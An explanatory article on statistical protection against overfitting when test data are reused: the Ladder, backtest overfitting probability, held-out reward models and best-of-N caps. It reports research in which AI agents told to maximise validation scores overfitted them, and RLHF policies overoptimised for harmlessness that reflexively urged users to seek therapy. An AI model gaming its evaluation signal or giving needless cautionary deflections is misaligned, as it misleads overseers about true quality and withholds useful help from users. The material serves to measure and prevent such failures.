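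The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out examples n, as long as the number of answers that use up the budget grows more slowly than n². In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the classifier from overfitting to the held-out data, and the accuracy it reported was correct to within about 0.04. Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings than their proof requires. In another test, where 20 attributes were informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

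### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. It publishes a new score only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.01, an entrant can see only about 100 improvements, no matter how many submissions they make.

The proof works by counting the possible histories of improvements. Each history determines the entrant's next submission, because the entrant has learned nothing else about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt can therefore list every submission that could arise and apply an ordinary correction to the whole list. The list is long, but the error grows only with the logarithm of its length.

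In a study of AI research agents, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used a version that reveals only whether each submission improved on the best so far. With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million possible histories up to the seventh improvement. On 5,000 examples, the guaranteed margin of error rises from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to only 4.7 at the seventh.

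The Ladder guarantees the accuracy of only the best score, not of every submission. It kept the bias small when Blum and Hardt attacked it, even after they adapted the attack to it. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed, but the entrants had overfitted little anyway. Entrants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* shows that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

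### How much reuse matters in practice

Bertran and colleagues gave Claude agents eight machine learning tasks, one of which was to train a reward model on 160,000 comparisons. The agents overfitted little on any task, even when they saw full validation scores, and did at least as well when they saw only whether each model was an improvement. The researchers then let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data.

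In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of different rules for accepting changes to a classifier. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and every round reused the same 2,000 test examples. The researchers counted an accepted change as false if it did not improve the classifier on 50,000 separate examples. Their method, REUSE, shows the language model only which change was accepted, if any, and corrects for every possible history of acceptances.

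| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if better than the current system | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Separate test of each change at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE gained far more than the Bonferroni rule, probably because it requires less evidence in early rounds and much more in later ones. But the Bonferroni rule also made no false acceptances, so these runs don't show that adaptive reuse caused errors an ordinary correction would miss. The simplest rule made 75 false acceptances but did as well as REUSE in the end. Most of the changes it accepted were real improvements, and the false ones evidently did little lasting harm.

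### A second reward model at every checkpoint

Suppose a developer trains a policy against one reward model and scores every checkpoint with a second. The second model's scores play no part in the search if the developer ignores them until training is over. If the developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest second score, that score is subject to the winner's curse. If the scores also guide the settings of the next run, later policies depend on the second model's errors, much as the majority vote depended on the leaderboard. The search uses the second score most when the developer adds it to the reward, because every training step then optimises it directly.

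Russo and Zou's bound, σ√(2I), roughly indicates how much each use can matter. σ measures the chance error in the second model's average score for a checkpoint, and I measures how much that model's scores influence the final choice. When picking one of 20 checkpoints, I is at most ln 20, so selection can inflate the average error by at most 2.4σ. If 50 yes-or-no answers guide the search, the limit is 8.3σ. A Ladder that stops after seven improvements lowers that limit to 5.8σ.

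These limits cover only what the search learns from the second model's answers. If both reward models favour long responses, optimising against the first also raises the second's score, even if nobody looks at that score during training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* notes that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors. Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder can remove these errors, because both protect only against chance in the choice of test prompts.

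Dilution could also occur by accident. Suppose a developer accepts a checkpoint only if its score exceeds a threshold based on the spread of earlier checkpoint scores. Saving many checkpoints while the score stays near its average would shrink that spread and lower the threshold without improving the policy.

A second signal can still be useful during training. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that stops reinforcement learning runs when their scores on separate evaluations indicate overoptimisation. In simulations, 98% of the runs it flagged were overoptimised, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy ones. One decision to stop reveals little about the evaluations. But if a developer keeps changing the settings and restarting until a run passes, they are searching for a policy that satisfies those evaluations. They then need another evaluation that played no part in those decisions.

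## Combinatorial cross-validation of backtests

Financial researchers usually have only one history, so they rarely have data they haven't already used in searching for a strategy. They usually compromise by holding back the last few years. Over two held-back years, an unskilled strategy has an 8% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 1, and a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is 1 has the same chance of losing money. If a researcher tests 20 independent unskilled strategies on the same two years, the chance that at least one scores above 1 is about 80%.

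Holding back more data has its own drawbacks. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against holding back data when there are fewer than 1,000 observations, which is almost 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. Holding back the most recent data removes what is often most relevant to designing the strategy, but the oldest data are a poor test of how it will perform now. Whichever period the researcher holds back, testing on a different one might have led to the opposite conclusion.

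Their alternative, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV), uses every part of the history both to choose a strategy and to test the choice.

### The procedure

1. Put the returns of all N trials in a matrix, with one row per date and one column per trial. All columns must cover the same dates.
2. Cut the rows into an even number S of consecutive blocks of equal length.
3. Take half of the blocks as in-sample data and the other half as out-of-sample data, keeping the blocks in their original order.
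4. Score every trial on the in-sample half and note the winner.
5. Rank all the trials on the out-of-sample half, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. If the winner's rank is r, its relative rank is ω = r/(N + 1).
6. Compute the logit of the relative rank, λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is zero at the median and negative below it.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every possible choice of S/2 blocks.

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which λ is zero or negative. Twelve blocks give 924 splits, 16 give 12,870 and 24 give about 2.7 million. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks in most cases. With four years of daily data, each block then covers three months, which is long enough to preserve most short-term patterns in the returns.

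The two halves are the same size, so the scores in both are about equally precise. But each choice uses only half of the history, whereas the researcher's actual choice uses all of it and should be more reliable.

### A small example

Suppose a researcher tests four strategies over four blocks. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score is total return in percent instead of the Sharpe ratio.

| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
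|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four:

| In-sample blocks | Winner and its return | Out-of-sample returns of A, B, C, D | Winner's rank | ω | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A, 6 | −1, 1, 7, 3 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 3, 4 | C, 7 | 6, 5, 4, −1 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
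| 1, 3 | A, 8 | −3, 8, 4, 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 2, 4 | B, 8 | 8, −2, 7, 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 1, 4 | C, 6 | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 2, 3 | C, 5 | 5, 3, 6, 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.39 |

The winner ranks below the median in four of the six splits, so PBO is 0.67.

Bailey and colleagues also use the splits to calculate the probability of loss, the share of splits in which the winner loses money out of sample. Here it is 50%, which differs from PBO because in the second split C ranked below the median but still earned 4%. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers test trading systems built on language models, stresses the same distinction. PBO can also be low when every strategy loses money, as long as the winner loses less than most.

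The method also regresses the winner's out-of-sample score on its in-sample score. In the example, the slope is about −2.5. Bailey and colleagues expect a negative slope in most practical cases because, they say, a strategy fitted too closely to the past becomes unfit for the future. But part of the slope comes from splitting a fixed total return into two halves. C's returns in the two halves always add up to 11, so its three wins (7 then 4, 6 then 5, 5 then 6) lie on a line with a slope of −1, even though C made money in every block. A negative slope is therefore weak evidence of overfitting.

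The last check tests for stochastic dominance by comparing the winners' out-of-sample results with those of all the trials. The winners dominate in the first-order sense if, for every return x, they are at least as likely to reach x as a trial picked at random, and more likely for some x. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then prefer the winner to a random pick. Second-order dominance is a weaker condition, under which investors who dislike risk should still prefer the winner. Neither holds in the example, because the winners earned 1.5% on average out of sample, while a strategy picked at random would have earned 3% on average.

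### What counts as a high PBO

Bailey and colleagues applied CSCV to the 8,800 calendar rules they had tried on a random walk. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, but PBO was 55%, and the winner lost money out of sample in 53% of splits. They then simulated prices with a real seasonal effect by raising average returns on the first five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but PBO fell to 13%.

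They also tested CSCV on simulated strategies whose Sharpe ratios were all zero, except for one in some cases. With 1,000 days of returns, or about four years, and 100 strategies, they found the following:

| Sharpe ratio of the exceptional strategy | PBO | PBO with 200 strategies | PBO with 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all zero) | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
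| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.04 |

PBO changes in the right direction, but the high values come partly from the simulation's design, which shifted each series so that its measured Sharpe ratio over the whole history was exactly 0, 1 or 2. An unskilled strategy that did well in one half of the history therefore had to do badly in the other. In an ordinary random walk, the two halves are independent, so an unskilled strategy that wins in one half has an even chance of ranking above the median in the other. PBO then averages about 0.5, close to the 55% for the calendar rules. By a rough calculation, the case with 100 strategies, one of which has a Sharpe ratio of 1, would give a PBO of 0.44 without the shift, instead of 0.7 to 0.8.

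The same problem affects their test of accuracy. CSCV's estimates differed from a theoretical calculation by 2.1 percentage points on average and by 9.9 at most. But that calculation assumed the same shift, so the agreement doesn't show how accurate CSCV is on unadjusted returns.

Bailey and colleagues also calculate that 12,870 splits give PBO a standard error below 0.0045. This would be right if the splits were independent samples, but they all reuse the same 16 blocks. Koshiyama and Firoozye criticise Bailey and colleagues for not analysing how strongly the out-of-sample sets are correlated.

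The case of two strategies shows how much this matters. Let d be the difference between their average returns over the whole history, and assume they are equally volatile. In any split, the difference is d + e in one half and d − e in the other, because the two must average d. The in-sample winner loses out of sample when these have opposite signs, which happens when e is larger than d in absolute value. Across all the splits, e is approximately normal, and its standard deviation equals the standard error of d. PBO is therefore approximately

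P(|z| > |d| / standard error of d)

where z is a standard normal draw. This is the ordinary two-sided p-value for whether the two strategies differ. If they are equally good, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so PBO is as likely to be below 0.05 as above 0.95. Using more blocks can't reduce that variation, because it comes from having only one history.

In this case, a PBO well above 0.5 means that the strategies' results over the whole history are closer together than they would usually be by chance, so the strategy that leads in one half tends to trail in the other.

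### Purging, embargoes and models that need training

CSCV works on finished return series and doesn't train anything. A forecasting model needs a different method, because the researcher has to refit it for each split and keep information from the test period out of the training data.

The traditional method is walk-forward testing, in which the researcher trains the model on past data, tests it on the next period, then moves forward and repeats. This copies how an investor would use the model, but early models have little training data, and the result depends on one sequence of events.

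Combinatorial purged cross-validation, which López de Prado introduced in 2018, trains models on many combinations of blocks of data and tests each one on the remaining blocks. With six blocks and two tested at a time, there are 15 splits, and each block is tested five times. Joining the results in date order gives five complete backtests, or paths, instead of one. In general, K blocks with k tested at a time give C(K, k) splits and C(K, k) × k/K paths, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of K.

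Some of the training data come from just before or after a test period, which can leak information about that period. Suppose each observation's label, the quantity the model learns to predict, is the return over the next 20 days. If a test period starts on day 501, an observation from day 490 has a label that runs to day 510, so it includes returns from the test period. Purging removes such observations from the training data. An embargo removes further observations after each test period, because their inputs, such as moving averages, can still reflect prices from that period.

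*Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used this method to test neural networks that choose portfolios. The paper divided its data into ten blocks and tested on eight at a time, which gave 45 splits and 36 paths, with purging and embargo periods of 21 trading days each. The 36 paths are not independent, for the same reason that CSCV's splits are not. Each split left only two blocks for training, so the average model learned from just 3.5 years of data.

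Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that every such scheme involves a trade-off. Let α be the share of the history in the smallest training set, β the share that the tests cover, and Λ the largest share that any model learns from dates after its test begins. Then

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ

The tested dates make up β of the history, so the period before the earliest one is at most 1 − β of it. The model tested on that earliest date can train on this period and on at most Λ of the later data, so α is at most 1 − β + Λ. Walk-forward testing never trains on later data, so Λ is zero. If its tests cover 60% of the history, its first model can train on at most 40%.

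According to Li, the harm from training on later data depends on how close those data are to the test period, not on how much of them there is. When Li ran five-fold cross-validation on pure noise, randomly shuffling the dates produced a correlation of 0.32 between forecasts and outcomes, because shuffling puts a test date's immediate neighbours in the training set. Keeping each fold as one continuous period reduced the correlation to 0.004, although the models trained on just as much later data. An embargo works by removing nearby dates from the training set, as long as the influence of past prices fades quickly. It can't help when the market changes, because a model trained on later data has already seen conditions that an investor at the time could not have known.

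Arian, Norouzi and Seco compared these methods on synthetic data in 2024. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) reports that they found combinatorial purged cross-validation best at limiting overfitting, and adds that walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic simulation. Li's result suggests that the ranking could depend on how quickly the influence of past prices fades in the synthetic data and how much the simulated markets change.

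### What PBO cannot show

PBO evaluates the method used to choose a strategy rather than the strategy itself. In the small example, C made money in all four blocks and had by far the highest total, so a researcher with the whole history would have picked it. Yet PBO was 0.67, because choosing on half of the data often led to A or B instead.

PBO can also be high when the candidates are all good. Bailey and colleagues give the example of strategies with high but similar Sharpe ratios, where choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. *Mitigating Return Drag and Regime Whipsaws in Sector Rotation* (2026) probably describes such a case. It reports results for nine settings of a strategy that moves money between industries, using 65 months of returns. PBO was 0.85, but the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.9976. According to the paper, the high PBO is a sign that the best setting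 is unstable, not that the strategy is bad. Nine versions of one strategy are likely to have nearly equal results, and PBO rises above 0.5 when results are that close.

PBO depends on which trials are included. If the researcher in the small example adds two strategies that lose 5% in every block, they never win, but they raise every winner's rank by two places, and PBO falls from 0.67 to 0.5. With four such strategies it falls to zero, even though the original strategies and their returns haven't changed. Bailey and colleagues warn against adding trials that are bound to fail. They also warn against hiding trials, which they say makes PBO too low, but hiding the losing strategies in this example would raise it.

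Researchers have to decide what counts as a trial. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* considers an experiment with four prompts, three memory settings and five runs of each combination. A researcher who compares average results has 12 trials, while one who keeps the best single run has 60. CSCV requires the dated returns of every trial, so nobody can calculate PBO from a published table of averages. Bailey and colleagues recommend including only the final result of each search that uses earlier scores to design later trials. They also warn that a researcher who chooses strategies by their PBO will overfit to PBO.

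CSCV addresses only the part of the gap due to chance in finite data. If a backtest omits trading costs, both halves omit them, and the ranks can agree perfectly. Gençay's planted strategy, which used future prices, passed the PBO test as easily as the deflated Sharpe ratio test. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, proposes an audit that could catch some such leaks. It runs the researcher's whole procedure on simulated markets where nothing is predictable, and rejects the procedure if it still produces significant results. A strategy that uses future prices should fail this audit, because it would make money even on a random walk.

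CSCV cannot detect a change in the market after the history ends, since every split comes from the same history. It only partly accounts for changes within that history, although Bailey and colleagues say that it does account for them. Suppose a trade worked in the first eight of 16 blocks and then stopped working. In 87% of the splits, each half contains between three and five of the good blocks, so the trade does well in both halves and PBO can be low. Only one of the 12,870 splits uses the first eight blocks for selection and the last eight for testing, as an investor would have had to do.

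## Held-out reward models and limits on the search

The out-of-sample half of a backtest contains real returns, so it shows what the chosen strategy would have earned. Held-out preference comparisons contain real judgements, but only of existing responses, and an optimised policy writes new ones. To judge the policy with those comparisons, a developer must first train a second reward model on them, so the out-of-sample score is also an estimate with its own errors.

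### Two reward models from one dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of a held-out reward model at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers split their comparisons into two equal halves and trained a reward model on each. They used reinforcement learning to optimise policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the first model, and scored them with the second throughout training. Because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, they subtracted each reward model's average score on a common set of several thousand samples from its scores.

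The two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's score exceeded the second's. This gap shows that the first model's score had become too optimistic, but it doesn't show that the policy got worse, since independent noise in the first model would also produce a gap.

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. When Bai and colleagues trained each policy against a reward model of the same size, the policies trained against small models eventually scored poorly on a held-out reward model with 52 billion parameters. Policy size and reward model size changed together in those runs, but Gao and colleagues later held policy size fixed and found the same pattern. Larger held-out models also separated good policies from weaker ones more clearly, so a small one may miss a real difference.

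Bai and colleagues warn that these experiments are not conclusive, because the two reward models may fail in the same way.

### A full equivalent of CSCV

A single split gives a single result, whereas CSCV repeats the test on every balanced split. No published study appears to have done this with reward models, so the following procedure is a construction rather than an established method:

1. Divide the M comparisons into an even number of blocks, keeping all comparisons for the same prompt in one block.
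2. Pick half of the blocks. Train one reward model on them and another on the rest.
3. Optimise several policies against the first model, using different training settings, and choose the one with the highest average score from that model on a set of test prompts.
4. Rank all these policies by their average score from the second model.
5. Repeat for every choice of half the blocks, and report the share of splits in which the chosen policy ranks below the median.

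The developer has to run the optimisation in step 3 from scratch for each split. If they reused policies optimised against a reward model trained on all the comparisons, labels from both halves would have influenced those policies, and neither half would be out-of-sample.

The procedure therefore takes a lot of compute. With 16 blocks, it needs 12,870 reward models and a set of reinforcement learning runs for each. With four blocks, it needs only six reward models, but the result then depends heavily on how the comparisons happened to be split into blocks. Best-of-N takes less compute because it involves no policy training and every reward model can score the same responses.

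The first model's average score always rises with N, so choosing N by that score would mean picking the largest N every time. The developer can instead use the first model to select a response at each N, then keep the N whose selected responses score highest under the second model. Because the second model was used to choose N, a fair estimate of how well that N works would need a third model.

Splitting the comparisons also weakens the reward models. A developer with 3,000 comparisons would train each model on 1,500, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' models needed to do much better than guessing. The test would then overstate the errors of a final model trained on all 3,000.

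The nearest published practice comes from robotics. *PAVE* (2026) trains robot policies using critics, which are learned models that estimate how well a recorded episode will turn out. It cross-fits them, so each critic trains on one part of the data and scores another. On separate episodes, the average error was 0.054 for a critic that had trained on the episodes it labelled, 0.048 with two-fold cross-fitting and 0.047 with five folds. The robots' average success rate was also higher with cross-fitting. The gain in accuracy is modest, and *PAVE* uses cross-fitting to improve training labels rather than to detect overoptimisation.

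### Errors that both halves share

Suppose the first model's score for a response is X + C + A and the second's is X + C + B. X is the true reward, C is an error that both models share, and A and B are separate chance errors with equal variance. If all four are independent and normal with a mean of zero, then for a response with a score of s from the first model,

expected score from the second model = s × (Var(X) + Var(C)) / (Var(X) + Var(C) + Var(A))

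expected true reward = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(C) + Var(A))

The second model removes the effect of A but not that of C. In the earlier best-of-100 example, the true reward and the error each had a variance of 1, and the winner's proxy reward of 3.55 overstated its true reward by 1.77. If half of the error variance is shared, the second model scores the winner at 2.66 on average, which is 0.89 below the proxy reward but still 0.89 above the true reward.

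The two models can share errors that come from wrong labels or wrong extrapolation. For example, both halves of the comparisons would teach a model to overrate extremely long answers. The models may still disagree about unfamiliar responses, where their chance errors are probably larger. That could explain why the scores in Anthropic's experiment diverged only after much training. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right.

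In a likely example from an earlier stage of the same project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues attribute this to overoptimising for harmlessness. Their labellers had chosen the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model could learn what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful reply would look like. Any half of those comparisons would lack the same information.

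Errors of this kind can be large even when the second model is very accurate on average. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove this for models that predict the outcomes of decisions nobody has taken. A simplified version of their first example concerns the dose of a treatment. The benefit rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to 0 at a full dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. With unlimited data, the line predicts a benefit of 0.995 times the dose, and its typical error is only 0.06. The analyst recommends a full dose and promises a benefit of 0.995, but the patient gets no benefit. A second analyst with separate data would fit the same line and confirm the promise.

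In that example, the line is too simple to describe the truth, but the model in the second example could describe it. Refugees go to city A or city B, and their outcomes depend on a personal characteristic x but not on the city. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the data contain little evidence about whether x matters in both cities or only in B. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation that penalises large coefficients, divides the effect of x equally between the two explanations. The fitted model then predicts that people with a negative x would do better in A, so the estimated gain from sending them there is positive when the true gain is zero. If x has a standard normal distribution, the false gain is about 0.2 times the effect of one unit of x. A model trained on a separate set of refugees divides the effect in the same way and gives nearly the same false gain.

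More data on city A would remove this second error, so it belongs to S − L, the part of the gap due to finite data. But the error has nearly the same size and direction in every sample. Data splitting can therefore miss part of the finite-data error as well as the errors that more data would not remove.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee placement, using 33,000 past placements in 43 locations and outcomes designed so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%, so false gains can be large in a realistic setting. The simulation doesn't show how large they would be under a held-out model, because the researchers evaluated each assignment with the model that had produced it, or with versions retrained on resampled copies of the same data. Retraining removed most of the false gain for one type of model, some of it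 for another and none for the third.

A second reward model with a different origin may share fewer errors with the first. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) optimised image generators for one score and checked them with another. One score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and the other rates the picture's beauty without using the prompt. The method raised both scores, which the paper interprets as a sign of minimal overoptimisation. This check can catch quirks specific to one score, but it is harder to interpret than a split dataset because a fall in the second score may come from a real conflict between matching the prompt and beauty rather than from overoptimisation.

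### Checks against true outcomes

Evaluating a policy on real outcomes avoids the problem. Inverse propensity weighting does this by using only past cases where the actual decision matches the one the new policy would make. It divides each outcome by the probability of that decision, so rare decisions count for more. The estimate is unbiased if the past cases are independent of the policy and the probabilities are known, but it can be very noisy because few cases may match. In an earlier paper, Bastani and colleagues point out that such a correction fixes the estimate of a policy's value but doesn't produce a better policy.

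Past responses are of little use for evaluating a policy trained with reinforcement learning, because the policy would hardly ever write the same long answer word for word. Best-of-N is an exception. If a response scores higher on the reward model than a fraction u of the starting policy's responses, best-of-N is exactly N·uᴺ⁻¹ times as likely to produce it as the starting policy is. A developer can therefore label one batch of responses from the starting policy and reweight them by this factor to estimate the true reward at any N. A larger N requires more labels because the weight falls on fewer responses. For best-of-64, 1,000 labelled responses give an estimate only about as precise as 31 responses selected by best-of-64 itself.

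Gui and colleagues built an audit on this principle. They took 13 reward models and five public sets of tasks with checkable answers, which made 65 pairs. Each prompt came with 32 responses. For each pair, the audit works as follows:

1. Split the prompts into two folds.
2. In the first fold, compare the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring ones with the share among all 32.
3. If the top four are worse, cap N at the value that gave the best results in this fold. Otherwise, leave N at 32.
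4. Measure the effect of the cap on the second fold, then exchange the folds.

The top four were worse than average in six of the 65 pairs, all of them in code generation. In three of those six, best-of-N made results worse from the start. One of these reward models, Nemotron, had 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the failure. Another, Eurus-RM-7B, helped at two samples, but the share of correct programs then fell by 5.9 percentage points by 32 samples.

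Compared with always using 32 samples, the caps raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 pairs. The six pairs with a bad top gained an average of 9.24 points, which accounts for nearly all of the overall gain (6 × 9.24 / 65 = 0.85). The cap would therefore help a few developers a lot but give most of them no benefit.

The audit also predicted well where a cap would help, but a simpler measure did about as well. Gui and colleagues compared predictions by AUC, which here is the probability that a fold where the cap clearly helped gets a higher risk score than a fold where it didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The quality of the top four had an AUC of 0.983, and ordinary rank accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly, had 0.972. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042. The cap clearly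 helped in only nine of the 130 folds, too few to tell which measure is better. The spread of the highest scores, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, had an AUC of 0.355.

The audit uses true outcomes, so it catches errors whatever their cause, as long as they appear in the labelled responses. It can't rule out a fall beyond 32 samples, and its result may not carry over if the developer changes how the reward model receives its input. In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues used a reward model called Tulu-3 to score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy didn't clearly fall when the input included the question. When the input contained only the answers, accuracy peaked at four samples and then fell by 6 percentage points. The fall largely disappeared when they kept the question's place in the input but masked its content, so the change of format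 may have mattered more than the missing information.

### Solving for the best N

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, calculate the best N directly. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a batch of responses with both proxy and true rewards and converts the proxy rewards to ranks. With Q(u) as the average true reward at rank u, it then solves

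∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N ln u) uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0

The left side is the rate at which the average true reward changes with N. The factor 1 + N ln u is negative for ranks below exp(−1/N) and positive for ranks above it, so raising N shifts weight from the lower ranks to the higher ones. For N = 10, the dividing line is a rank of 0.905. At the best N, this shift stops increasing the average true reward.

Suppose Q(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. The true reward then rises with rank up to about the 95th percentile and drops to zero at the very top. The average true reward under best-of-N is

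V(N) = N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 100)

It rises from 0.49 for a single response to 0.82 at N = 10, the N that HedgeTune would choose. By N = 100 it is back to 0.49, so the developer would do just as well with one random response.

V(N) can have both a peak and a trough, which contradicts a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that it has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 and above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. V(N) then rises to 0.61 at three samples, falls to 0.05 at 50 and climbs to 0.99 at 5,000. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that V(N) has no more turning points than Q. A developer should therefore plot the whole estimated curve before trusting a single solution.

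HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). At λ = 0 every response is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the 5% of responses with the highest scores. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

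They also trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some cases with 25% label noise. When the true reward peaked and then fell, HedgeTune found settings that avoided the fall. The best setting was to ignore the proxy when optimising it lowered the true reward from the start. In the audit by Gui and colleagues, a rank-based version of soft best-of-N gained 0.0068 on average and 0.0916 in the six bad pairs, about the same as capping N.

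HedgeTune needs true rewards for its calibration batch. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a language model judge or a stronger, more expensive reward model could supply them. But if either shares the proxy's errors, HedgeTune will set N too high. Shared errors are also why a held-out reward model can confirm a false gain.

### New labels for the optimised policy

In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent of new market data is fresh human judgements of the optimised policy's responses. The developer can use these judgements to test the policy, and also to train a new reward model and continue optimising.

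Gao and colleagues derived a formula for repeated rounds, under which k rounds that each stop at their peak would give k times the gain of one. The gain can't keep growing this way indefinitely, and they expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

The formula doesn't specify what to do with the old comparisons. A developer can train each new reward model on the latest comparisons alone or on all those collected so far, and can also combine reward models from different rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines these options in experiments with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The latest comparisons cover the kind of response the current policy produces. The paper's hypothesis is that adding the older ones will reduce overoptimisation and bring the reward model closer to the true reward.

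About once a week, Bai and colleagues had people compare responses from their newest policies, added these comparisons to the old data and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make responses less varied, so they collected comparisons of responses from several versions of the policy at once.

To separate the effect of fresh responses from that of having more data, they trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from early models. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 from models that used best-of-N, and 15,000 from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The improvement must therefore have come mainly from which responses the comparisons covered. This is good evidence that fresh labels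 reduce L − U, the part of the gap that arises when a policy moves away from its training data.

Even after these rounds, the reward model predicted a larger improvement than crowdworkers found. Much of the difference arose because a policy in training wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, while in the crowdworkers' tests the models being compared had written the earlier replies too. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came much closer to the human results. A second reward model that scored only replies to the training prompts would probably not have revealed this problem.

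Fresh labels also bring in the labellers' own mistakes and preferences. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers slightly less often than with the largest reward model. More rounds with the same crowdworkers would bring a policy closer to what they prefer, whether or not they are right.

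## How much a selected strategy's performance shrinks

An investor can estimate the true Sharpe ratio of a search's winner by moving its backtest result towards those of the other candidates, by an amount that depends on how noisy the results are. This helps predict what the strategy will earn, whereas the thresholds described earlier help decide whether to adopt it, and PBO rates the method of choosing it.

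### James–Stein shrinkage

Suppose an investor tests 100 strategies on four years of data. Their Sharpe ratios average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the best is 1.8. Chance alone gives each ratio a standard deviation of 1/√4 = 0.5, so it accounts for about 0.25 of the observed variance of 0.49. Real differences between strategies account for the other half, so the investor should expect only about half of the winner's lead over the average to last in future returns.

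The James–Stein estimator, which dates from 1961, makes this precise. In the version that Pav uses, every Sharpe ratio moves towards the average of all N:

estimate = average + s × (Sharpe ratio − average)

s = 1 − (N − 2) × noise variance / sum of squared deviations from the average

A negative s counts as zero. In the example, the sum of squared deviations is 99 × 0.49 = 48.5, so s = 1 − 98 × 0.25/48.5 = 0.495. The winner's estimated Sharpe ratio is 0.1 + 0.495 × 1.7 = 0.94, about half its value in the backtest. The factor s plays the same role as the fraction in the formula for regressional Goodhart, but the investor can calculate it from the scores and the length of the history.

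If true Sharpe ratios are normally distributed, the winner's true ratio has a 95% chance of being between about 0.25 and 1.6. Its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.53, far below the usual cutoff of 0.95. The test's threshold, 0.7 × 2.51 = 1.76, is calculated as if the whole spread of scores were luck, although about half comes from real differences. A strategy can therefore fail the test and still be a good investment.

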